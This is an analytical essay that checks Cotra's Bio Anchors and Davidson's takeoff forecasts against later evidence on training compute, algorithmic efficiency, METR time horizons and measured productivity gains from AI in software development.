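*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked the public record as of 12 August 2026 for training compute estimates of 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed (available only through the developer) and 35 open-weight (available for anyone to download). Every open-weight system had an estimate, but 19 of the closed systems had none, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Costa warns that the systems he chose are not a complete list, so 19 out of 27 is not an estimate for the whole industry. Still, the lack of any estimate for the 2026 closed systems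 is hard to attribute to selection alone.

Costa argues against treating these missing values as random, because whether a figure is available depends on the developer, the type of access and the date. Closed developers have trained most of the largest models, so the largest run with a known size is a lower bound on the largest run, and that bound has become looser since 2025. A trend fitted to the systems with estimates would rely increasingly on open-weight models, which tend to be smaller, and could show a slowdown that never happened.

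The available estimates vary widely in quality, and Epoch AI labels each one by confidence. Its figure for Doubao-pro, a Chinese model, is "high-precision" because the model's parameter count and training data size are available. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, labelled "speculative", with a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ based on comparison with other models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it worked backwards from comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to get a range spanning almost a factor of ten. Estimates derived from cost can't be used to check a forecast of FLOP per dollar, because Epoch AI had to assume a value for FLOP per dollar to produce them.

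FLOP has also become a less clear unit, because recent chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones, at twice the speed. *Slowdown After 2028* gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 if xAI and OpenAI trained them in 16-bit precision, and about twice that if they used 8-bit. Cotra foresaw this change and counted it as a factor of two in her price forecast. But when a developer reports a run in FLOP without giving the precision, the uncertainty is several times larger than the 25% gap between her forecast and the estimate for Grok 4.

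## Was progress in algorithms underestimated, and why?

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would cut the compute needed for transformative AI by a factor of about three to six between 2020 and 2025. Central estimates published since her forecast imply a factor of at least 40 over five years, and most imply 100 or more. These estimates vary widely, and they measure progress in existing AI systems rather than transformative AI.

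### Where Cotra's figure came from

Most of Cotra's evidence came from one experiment, reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained newer models until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model that recognises objects in photographs, and counted the FLOP this took. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as much computation per pass. The required compute therefore halved about every 16 months over those seven years.

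The factor of 44 depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer models' learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by two to four times.

Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. The first was that commercial software for a type of optimisation problem had halved its solving time every 13 months for 21 years, on fixed hardware. The second was a second-hand summary of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas of computing, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

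She then lowered these rates, partly because researchers cannot aim directly at a transformative model as they can at a narrow benchmark. She also thought such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. If, for example, a quarter of the compute went to a problem where algorithms never improved, the total requirement could fall by at most a factor of four, however fast the algorithms for the other problems improved.

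The resulting assumptions differed between anchors. The five-year gains below ignore the ceilings.

| Anchor | Compute halves every | Gain over five years | Largest gain allowed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2.7x | 100x |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 3.2x | 100x |
| Genome | 3 years | 3.2x | 1,000x |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 5.7x | 1,000x |
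| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 5.7x | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5.7x | 100,000x |

Her ceilings on algorithmic progress are also low compared with later estimates, though people who discuss her error usually mention only the halving times. If algorithms improved 3x a year, they would reach the short-horizon anchor's ceiling for the whole century in just over four years, and the medium-horizon anchor's in a little over six. Correcting only the halving times would therefore just postpone the underestimate.

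### Later estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied the same image benchmark without retraining anything. They collected published results for more than a hundred models and fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, its number of training images and its year. If newer models do better with the same compute and data, the equation attributes the difference to algorithms. The halving time comes from comparing the effect of a year with the effect of more compute:

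$$\text{halving time in years} = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}$$

Each *α* is the weight that the equation gives to the logarithm of compute or to the year. Their central values of 0.154 and 0.159 give a doubling time of about eight months. Refitting the equation to resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25. Cotra's fastest assumption of 24 months is just inside that interval, so this study alone can't rule it out. Davidson's choice is harder to defend than hers, because he kept a doubling time of two and a half years in 2023, after this study had appeared.

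Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to text. They used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, and measured how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. Their equation is a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as making the model and its dataset larger:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

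*L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text and *t* the time in years. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so better algorithms raise effective compute at the combined rate *g_N* + *g_D*. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Even a halving every 17.6 months is faster than any of Cotra's assumptions.

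Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, this progress compounds to about 22,000x, or 3x a year. Astral Codex Ten compares the same rate with Cotra's 1.3x. But Ho and colleagues warn against taking the total literally, because they never observed a gain of even 10,000x between two models in their data. They also had trouble separating algorithms from compute, since developers tended to introduce new methods and larger training runs at the same time, and an equation can easily misattribute gains from one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the total by a factor of ten, which would still leave about 2.4x a year.

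The highest of these estimates uses a much broader measure of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

The slope *k* is how much capability extra compute adds when the training method stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the method. Estimating *k* required families of models trained in several sizes with one method. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model. Their average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6x, a year.

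This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. The first two Llama families imply progress of 5x and 4x a year, but the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20x. Its slope is lower, so compute explains less of the improvement in AI and algorithms explain more. Ho and colleagues find this result suspicious but have no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimate would be between 4x and 5x.

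The table compounds each yearly rate over five years. The last column shows how much the rates differ over that time, not what happened from 2020 to 2025, because none of the studies measured exactly that period. The row for Gundlach and colleagues comes from experiments described below.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI (assumed) | 1.2x to 1.4x | – | 2.7x to 5.7x |
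| Hernandez and Brown | Image models, retrained | 1.7x | – | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1x | – | 41x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models, published results | 2.5x | 1.4x to 10x | 100x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, published results | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x | 140x |
| Astral Codex Ten | Epoch AI's rate | 3.0x | – | 243x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models on 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x | 7,800x |

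### Why the estimate was too low

Cotra's deliberate adjustment explains only about 30% of her underestimate, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% comes from the measurement she started from, a halving time of 16 months. Over five years, a halving time of two and a half years, near the middle of her range, gives a fourfold gain. The unadjusted 16 months would have given 13x, about one-eighteenth of the 243x implied by progress of 3x a year.

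The same paper also reported faster rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a 2014 translation system had fallen 61-fold in three years, a halving every six months. For a later translation system, it had fallen ninefold in one year. Progress in the game of Go was about as fast, and in the video game Dota it was faster still, though Hernandez and Brown discounted both results because each came from a single research group over a short period. In the main explanation of her estimate, Cotra uses the paper's figures for images and optimisation software and doesn't discuss translation. Her choice was defensible in 2020 because the image series was the longest, but translation was much closer to the language models that came to dominate AI.

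Cotra lowered Hernandez and Brown's 44x estimate, but they had thought it was probably too low. They measured progress only from AlexNet onward, so they left out any compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods. To show how large such savings might be, they guessed that DQN, an earlier game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

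Some readers noticed the weakness before the later studies came out. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blogger called Nostalgebraist objected to basing the forecast on one paper about image classifiers, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed in 2022 that progress would be faster.

Alexander's own explanation in Astral Codex Ten is that AlexNet was an easy benchmark. He writes that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that frontier AI is a hard task. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Erdil and Besiroglu did calculate halving times for different levels of accuracy on the image benchmark, and the results do differ by about a factor of ten:

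| Accuracy to match | Compute halves every |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Nearly all of the difference is in the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. The last row probably reflects their equation more than it reflects research, because the equation caps accuracy at a level set by the amount of training data. With the benchmark's standard dataset, their coefficients put that cap at about 86% in 2012 and 88% ten years later. When the target is near the cap, an older method needs almost unlimited compute to reach it, so any newer method that reaches it looks enormously more efficient.

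Even with a target of 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's, their halving time is half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. The difficulty of the target can't explain that difference, because Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months when they repeated their measurement with a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 model called ResNet-50.

The choice of images as a subject also explains little, since studies using broadly similar statistical methods estimated nine months for images and 8.4 months for language. The subject did matter within the Hernandez and Brown paper, where translation improved much faster than image recognition. But two studies of the same image benchmark disagreed by almost a factor of two, so the way researchers measured progress must explain part of the gap.

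### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues may have found a better explanation. They took a small modern language model, removed individual improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well as before. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move to the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, but the improvements overlap. Adding estimates from other research for better data and two further techniques brings the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x. Spread over 2012 to 2023, that is 1.5x a year, a little above Cotra's fastest assumption.

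They then repeated the comparison at different sizes. Before the transformer, developers commonly used a design called the LSTM for text. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. This happens if errors fall faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose that error is proportional to compute raised to the power −*a* for the LSTM and −*b* for the transformer. The saving from switching is then

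$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

where *C* is the compute an LSTM would use. If *a* and *b* are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, it keeps growing as developers spend more, even when nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates imply that the saving slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Another change that helps more at larger scales came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. The other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total reduction of about 3,360x,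 or 2.1x a year.

This would also explain why Hernandez and Brown found such slow progress. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 600,000 times less than GPT-3's, and gains that appear only in large training runs would not show up at that scale. The explanation is tentative because the experiments covered only text and used models with at most 29 million parameters. The 352x figure extrapolates from them by several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues say the figure is sensitive to how fast the LSTM improves with scale, which few researchers have studied. A better-tuned LSTM could reduce it considerably.

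If they are right, the 3x rate may also overstate how much algorithmic progress has lowered the requirement in Bio Anchors. Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, which already included the transformer, so gains over the LSTM don't lower it, even though those gains keep growing as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train ever larger transformers with one added technique. Efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by 63% every year, while efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

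Their figures give a rough estimate of progress from 2020 onwards. The 2022 correction gives 3.7x, and the other improvements give at most 2.6x, if all of them came after 2020. Together they give just under 10x in three years, or about 2.1x a year. Progress of 3x a year would have given 27x in that time, and Cotra's assumptions give between 1.8x and 2.8x. So the usual correction to her estimate may be too large, but her estimate was still too low. The 2022 correction alone may have contributed more than all the progress she expected in those three years, although it is unclear how many developers had been following the old advice. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated the gain from that correction at 2x to 4x.

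*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large training runs but suggests a possible reason: developers were expanding compute, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. It illustrates the dependence on scale with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is the quality of algorithms *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. In the alternative, it is

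$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*, and further improvements don't help until someone builds a larger computer. If researchers chose such algorithms because compute was plentiful, they might have found different ones with less of it. Past data can't settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

### Data, post-training and copying

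The estimates also differ in what they count as algorithmic progress, such as whether they include better training data. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues can't tell whether a gain came from a method that learns more from the same text or from a developer choosing better text. The distinction hardly matters for Cotra's purposes, since both reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their main total because the evidence was poor. One large comparison claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, but found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Multiplying the rough estimate for 2020 to 2023 by three to account for better data raises it to about 29x, or back to 3x a year.

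Post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, is harder to classify. It includes the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 2024 language-model study excludes post-training. The 2025 benchmark study includes it because benchmarks test finished models, and every model that set a new capability record in that study after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or a factor of about 1.6 a year over five years. Multiplying that by the 2.7x or 3x for pretraining gives 4.3x to 4.8x, which is close to the rate implied by the first two Llama families. Post-training could therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies.

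But reasoning models also use much more computation per answer, so developers have moved part of the computation saved in training to answering questions. Davidson's model has a separate option for this tradeoff, which lets a system run for longer on each problem. Anyone who turns on that option and also adds the gain from reasoning models to the model's rate of algorithmic progress will count the gain twice. Bio Anchors has no such option, so the gain has to be counted as algorithmic progress or left out.

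Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce something an AI system can already do. Hernandez and Brown measured this for AlexNet. A forecast of transformative AI depends instead on frontier progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a new level of capability falls before any system has reached it.

Catching up can take less compute because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). The small model's training compute then excludes the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their 2025 study for this reason. They still found faster progress, 9x a year instead of 6x, when they tracked the models with the best training methods for their date instead of the most capable models. This suggests that efficient smaller models improve faster than the most capable ones, but the estimates'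 ranges, 3x to 40x and 1x to 50x, overlap almost entirely.

Hernandez and Brown argued the opposite, that efficiency may often improve fastest before a capability first appears, while researchers are reducing the compute it needs from an infeasible amount to one that is large but feasible. Nobody can measure this early progress directly, because there is no earlier system with the capability to compare against. So it is unclear whether catch-up estimates are too high or too low for Cotra's purposes.

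### Could Cotra still have been right about transformative AI?

The best defence of Cotra is that she was estimating how fast the compute needed for transformative AI would fall, and no study or benchmark measures that. A halving time of two and a half years implies a fourfold gain over five years. That is too low by a factor of about three if the right comparison is image models retrained to match AlexNet, 60 if it is Epoch AI's rate, and almost 2,000 if it is the central estimate from 38 benchmarks. Treating any of these factors as the size of her error assumes that the measure behind it can stand in for what she was forecasting.

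Her reasons for expecting slower progress are easier to test. If researchers made rapid progress only on narrow tasks they could work on directly, a broad measure should have improved more slowly than a narrow one. But the 38 benchmarks show faster progress than text prediction alone, although the uncertainty is large and some of the difference comes from post-training. Developers also optimise for benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues say the ones they used probably lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. This comparison is therefore weak evidence against her argument.

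The same data gives some support to her other argument, about separate problems. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a software benchmark than their general capability predicted, but worse on one that involves images, so progress in one skill does not carry over fully to others. But the transformer spread from language to vision, and Hernandez and Brown thought that most of the techniques behind their 44x gain would apply to many tasks, though they acknowledged that the gains might be small for some kinds of reasoning.

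Suppose Cotra was right to expect slower progress on a transformative task. She lengthened the halving time from 16 months to about 30, so she expected progress on such a task to be about half as fast as on the image benchmark. Slowing language-model progress by the same proportion reduces 2.1x a year to 1.5x and 3x to 1.8x. Over five years, the slower rates compound to between 7x and 19x, compared with the 4x she assumed. To get 4x, she would have had to slow the original language-model rates by a factor of about three to four, and she gave no reason for so large a slowdown.

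## What did the models imply about AI capabilities by 2025?

Neither model includes a detailed forecast of what AI could do in 2025. Bio Anchors gives the probability that a developer can afford to train a transformative model by each year, but it does not predict the test scores or skills that would come before such a model. Cotra said in 2022 that she was unsure what her framework implied about the near term, because it compares AI models with brains rather than with earlier AI models. As an example of the difficulty, she asked how well a mouse would write code if evolution had selected mice for coding. Davidson's model is a little easier to check because it gives the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate in each year, but nobody measures that share as he defined it.

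### Scoring the probability forecast

Cotra's probability curve starts in 2025. Readers of the curve report values of 5.2% by 2028, 7.7% by 2030, 10.6% by 2032 and 17.4% by 2036, which agrees with the roughly 8% before 2030 in Epoch AI's summary. The curve rises by about 1.2 percentage points a year between 2028 and 2030, and by 1.5 points between 2031 and 2032. If the yearly increases shrink at the same rate going back to 2025, the probability for that year was between 2% and 3%.

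Cotra's curve therefore gave a probability of about 97.5% that transformative AI would still be unaffordable in 2025. Nobody had built it by then, as her forecast led people to expect, but so would a forecast with a median 15 years earlier. One participant in a forum discussion compared her forecast to life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 had a median of about 30 more years to live, and about 5% of such women died within 15 years, so finding one of them alive in 1995 would be a poor test of that median.

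The test is even weaker because Cotra forecast when a developer could afford the training, which nobody can observe directly. A developer might have had enough money in 2025 and spent it on something else. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, guessed that up to four years could pass between a transformative model becoming affordable and having a transformative effect. If so, the absence of transformative AI in 2025 mostly tests the forecast's probability that it was affordable in the early 2020s, which was close to zero.

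Forecasters can measure how much such evidence is worth in bits. If forecaster A gave probability *p_A* to what happened and forecaster B gave it *p_B*, then

$$\text{A's advantage in bits} = \log_2 \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

One bit means A gave the outcome twice the probability B did. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand would now favour A by two to one.

Hobbhahn's forecast is a useful second one because he kept Cotra's method but changed her inputs. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computing power, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. He also gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors, though he assumed that hardware prices would fall slightly more slowly. His best guess had a median of 2036, with a 10% probability by about 2025. The table compares his probabilities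 with Cotra's for three possible outcomes, as if someone could observe whether training a transformative model was affordable.

| Outcome | Cotra's probability | Hobbhahn's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not affordable by 2025 | about 97.5% | about 90% | Cotra, 0.12 bits |
| Affordable by 2036 | 17% | 50% | Hobbhahn, 1.5 bits |
| Not affordable by 2036 | 83% | 50% | Cotra, 0.7 bits |

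Cotra's model scores about an eighth of a bit better than Hobbhahn's on the record to 2025, so someone who had trusted both equally would now put 52% on hers and 48% on his. The comparison is uneven, because Hobbhahn had two more years of evidence when he wrote. He later moved further from Cotra's view, and by December 2023 he thought that his most aggressive set of inputs had been right and that his median was 2030 or earlier.

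A friend of Cotra's used the same kind of arithmetic to defend her against a critic who had expected advanced AI sooner. He recalled that she had given a 15% probability to artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving before 2036, and guessed that about 10 percentage points of that fell between 2025 and 2036. Some people with shorter timelines might have given that period 40%. If AGI does arrive then, they would score better than her by log₂(40/10), or two bits, which he did not consider a massive difference. He added that some of them had put substantial probability on AGI arriving before the time he was writing, and should lose points for that.

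The arithmetic is right, but two bits is a fair amount to learn from a single event. It would move someone who trusted both sides equally to 80% on the side with shorter timelines. The 40% is also his guess at what other people believed, since many of Cotra's critics never published a probability. His more general point is more convincing. Forecasters with medians of 2050 and 2035 can give quite similar probabilities to what happens in the next five years, even though they seem to disagree sharply.

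### Effective horizon length and METR's time horizon

Effective horizon length, a quantity Cotra uses in Bio Anchors, sounds like something researchers have since measured. It is how much experience a model needs for each unit of training feedback. Epoch AI describes it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that learns to answer true-or-false questions about a sentence, the effective horizon might be the length of the sentence. The training requirement is multiplied by this length, so a model whose data points take 1,000 subjective seconds each instead of one needs 1,000 times as much compute to train.

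Cotra thought a long horizon might be necessary mainly for training a model to learn new skills efficiently. This might require many training examples of learning something from scratch, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics. Feedback would come only at the end of each attempt, so every data point would take about as long as a person needs to learn the skill. This possibility raised her median estimate of the effective horizon to several subjective hours.

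METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve that relates how long a task takes people to the chance that the AI completes it. The METR time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or some other stated rate. The values below come from the table METR published in January 2026 with its updated set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*.

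| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce GPT-5's horizon to 171 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's to 256 minutes. Growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would then be 73-fold over 32 months instead of 91-fold, so the correction makes little difference to the trend.

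The choice of success rate matters more. METR (2026) warns that its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizon, because its curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit both ends separately. If an AI improves at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the AI is no worse at short tasks.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats Cotra's horizons and METR's as the same quantity. He describes Cotra's as how far ahead an AI needs to plan. He then argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and are working through tasks that take hours, without being AGI. He concludes that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor (the short-horizon neural network anchor).

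That conclusion does not follow, because effective horizon length describes the feedback a model gets in training, while METR's horizon describes what the finished model can do. METR's horizon can change greatly while effective horizon length stays the same. GPT-2 had a METR horizon of two seconds, according to a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and GPT-4's was about 100 times longer. Yet OpenAI trained both mainly to predict the next piece of text, with feedback after every piece.

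The short-horizon anchor also requires more training compute than anyone has used. Under this anchor, a model somewhat larger than the brain would be transformative after about 10³² FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved 3x a year from 2020 to 2025, that is equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 800 times too little. Even at 6x a year, the highest central estimate of algorithmic progress, it falls short by a factor of 26. Cotra told Filan that the neural network anchors start at very roughly 10³¹ FLOP, which Grok 4 does not reach under either assumption. To rule out the short-horizon anchor, somebody would have to train a model at the scale it requires and find that it was not transformative.

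The evidence counts against the lifetime anchor, whose median is only 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 12 times that much effective compute if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, or about twice that much if it improved 2.1x a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so some of the probability on this anchor should move to higher compute requirements. Cotra gave the anchor only 5%, so this changes her overall forecast little.

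If anything, METR's results make the short-horizon anchor more plausible. Models trained mostly on next-word prediction have completed tasks that take people hours, which fits the view of some of Cotra's reviewers that short-horizon training can be enough for long tasks. The evidence is less clear from late 2024 on, when developers began to train reasoning models with feedback on whole problems. That training has a longer effective horizon, so it could explain part of the rapid growth in METR's figures since then. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR lists 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes and unclear standards of success, and finds that these lower AI systems' performance more than people's.

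The choice of horizon can matter, because the medians of the short and long anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to about 13 years at the growth rates Cotra assumed after 2025. Alexander says the choice hardly matters, since the forecast has to cover about 12 orders of magnitude anyway. He is right that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the combined forecast.

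Nobody has found a good way to measure the effective horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines whether a task's horizon predicts the compute needed to learn it. It tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use the idea in practice to estimate the compute required for transformative AI, because they can't measure horizons accurately and because developers can cut much of the compute needed, for example by training a model on easy versions of a task before hard ones. So one of the most important inputs in Bio Anchors was almost as uncertain in 2025 as it was in 2020.

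### Davidson's automation forecast

In the takeoff model with its original settings, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by around 2036. This date assumes that developers can run a trained system for longer on each problem. Without that option, the date is perhaps three years later.

Either way, the model implied much less than 20% in 2025. Davidson's best guess was that the 20% level requires 10³² effective FLOP. Grok 4's training compute, multiplied by the fourfold gain in algorithms that he assumed for 2020 to 2025, is 2 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP, which is 4.7 orders of magnitude too low. If algorithms improved 3x a year, the shortfall is still 2.9 orders of magnitude.

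Davidson counts a task only if automating it would be profitable and take a firm no more than a year. If an AI system drafts contracts well but a law firm would need three years to reorganise its records around it, contract drafting doesn't count. A task does count if firms could automate it profitably within a year but haven't. Because he weights tasks by their value in 2020, the total excludes jobs that AI creates, such as checking its output.

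There is more evidence for software development than for any other occupation. Davidson's formula for how automation multiplies output implies that AI that had automated 20% of developers' tasks should raise their output by 25% to 95%. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a range for the share of tasks automated from a measured gain in output.

In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20%. They were unusually hard to help because they knew their code well. But the trial is the closest of these studies to Davidson's profitability condition, and it is a strong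 reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Other studies found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three experiments covering nearly 5,000 developers at large companies. Developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. A later observational study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

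| Study and measure | Effect of AI | Implied share of developers' tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, time per task | 19% longer | none |
| Cui and colleagues, tasks completed | 26% more | 7% to 21% |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 30% more | 8% to 23% |
| Demirer and colleagues, coding activity | up to 180% more | 29% to 64% |

The last column is a rough conversion. It assumes AI raises output only by taking over whole tasks, but much of the gain probably comes from developers doing the same tasks faster with AI's help. It also treats a completed task or a release as a fixed amount of value. The gap between activity and releases suggests the value isn't fixed, and that measures closer to the finished product give much lower figures.

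Software is also only part of cognitive work. If it makes up 10% of the value of that work, which is probably an overestimate, and AI could readily automate 23% of it, that would add 2.3 percentage points to Davidson's measure. For the total to reach 20%, AI would also have to do a great deal of the work in law, management, teaching, medicine and sales.

Surveys of firms cover the whole economy, but they measure something further from Davidson's variable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. These figures are close to Davidson's 20% only by coincidence, because the survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that uses it for half its work. If all firms were the same size and 18% of them used AI for 5% of their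 tasks, AI would be doing less than 1% of tasks. But adoption could also be far below Davidson's variable, because firms that use no AI might be able to automate quite a lot of their work within a year.

AI companies report the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong. In February 2026 the company rated Claude as leading under 1% of its AI research and development, although that share rose quickly later in the year. Anthropic's staff also have unlimited access to the newest models and unusual skill in using them, so the company's high share of AI-written code doesn't mean an ordinary firm could profitably match it within a year.

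METR's time horizons don't measure how much AI speeds up research. METR explains that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing the rest by hand. That takes data such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools. An AI that completes four-hour tasks half the time may save a developer almost nothing if checking each attempt takes three hours.

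The evidence makes it unlikely that AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by the end of 2025. A 20% share implies at least 25% more output from cognitive work once firms have reorganised, and no large economy had seen an increase close to that. The evidence is too coarse to show whether the share had reached 6%, the point at which Davidson expected companies and governments to "wake up" and spend much more. His automation forecast for 2025 has therefore passed an easy test, as Cotra's probability curve did.

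### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She moved the date by which she gave it a 15% chance from 2036 to 2030, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. That increase triples the odds, a change of 1.6 bits. The absence of transformative AI in 2025 contributes less than a tenth as many bits to the comparison with Hobbhahn.

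Surprising capabilities account for little of this change. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and faster progress than expected came near the end. She had not followed particular tests closely, but she knew that AI had beaten forecasters' predictions on some of them and was unsure how much weight to give this. A commenter replied that two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of exam questions in many subjects, accounted for most of the surprise, and that both records came from combining fairly simple, known techniques with a huge amount of compute. If so, the surprise was further evidence that scaling works, which Cotra already believed. She had given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would eventually produce a transformative model, and she saw the lack of any obvious barrier by 2022 as only a modest reason to raise it.

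Her most important reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly build the more general system. If people would need ten years to get from that model to the more general system, and AI made the field ten times faster, it would take one year.

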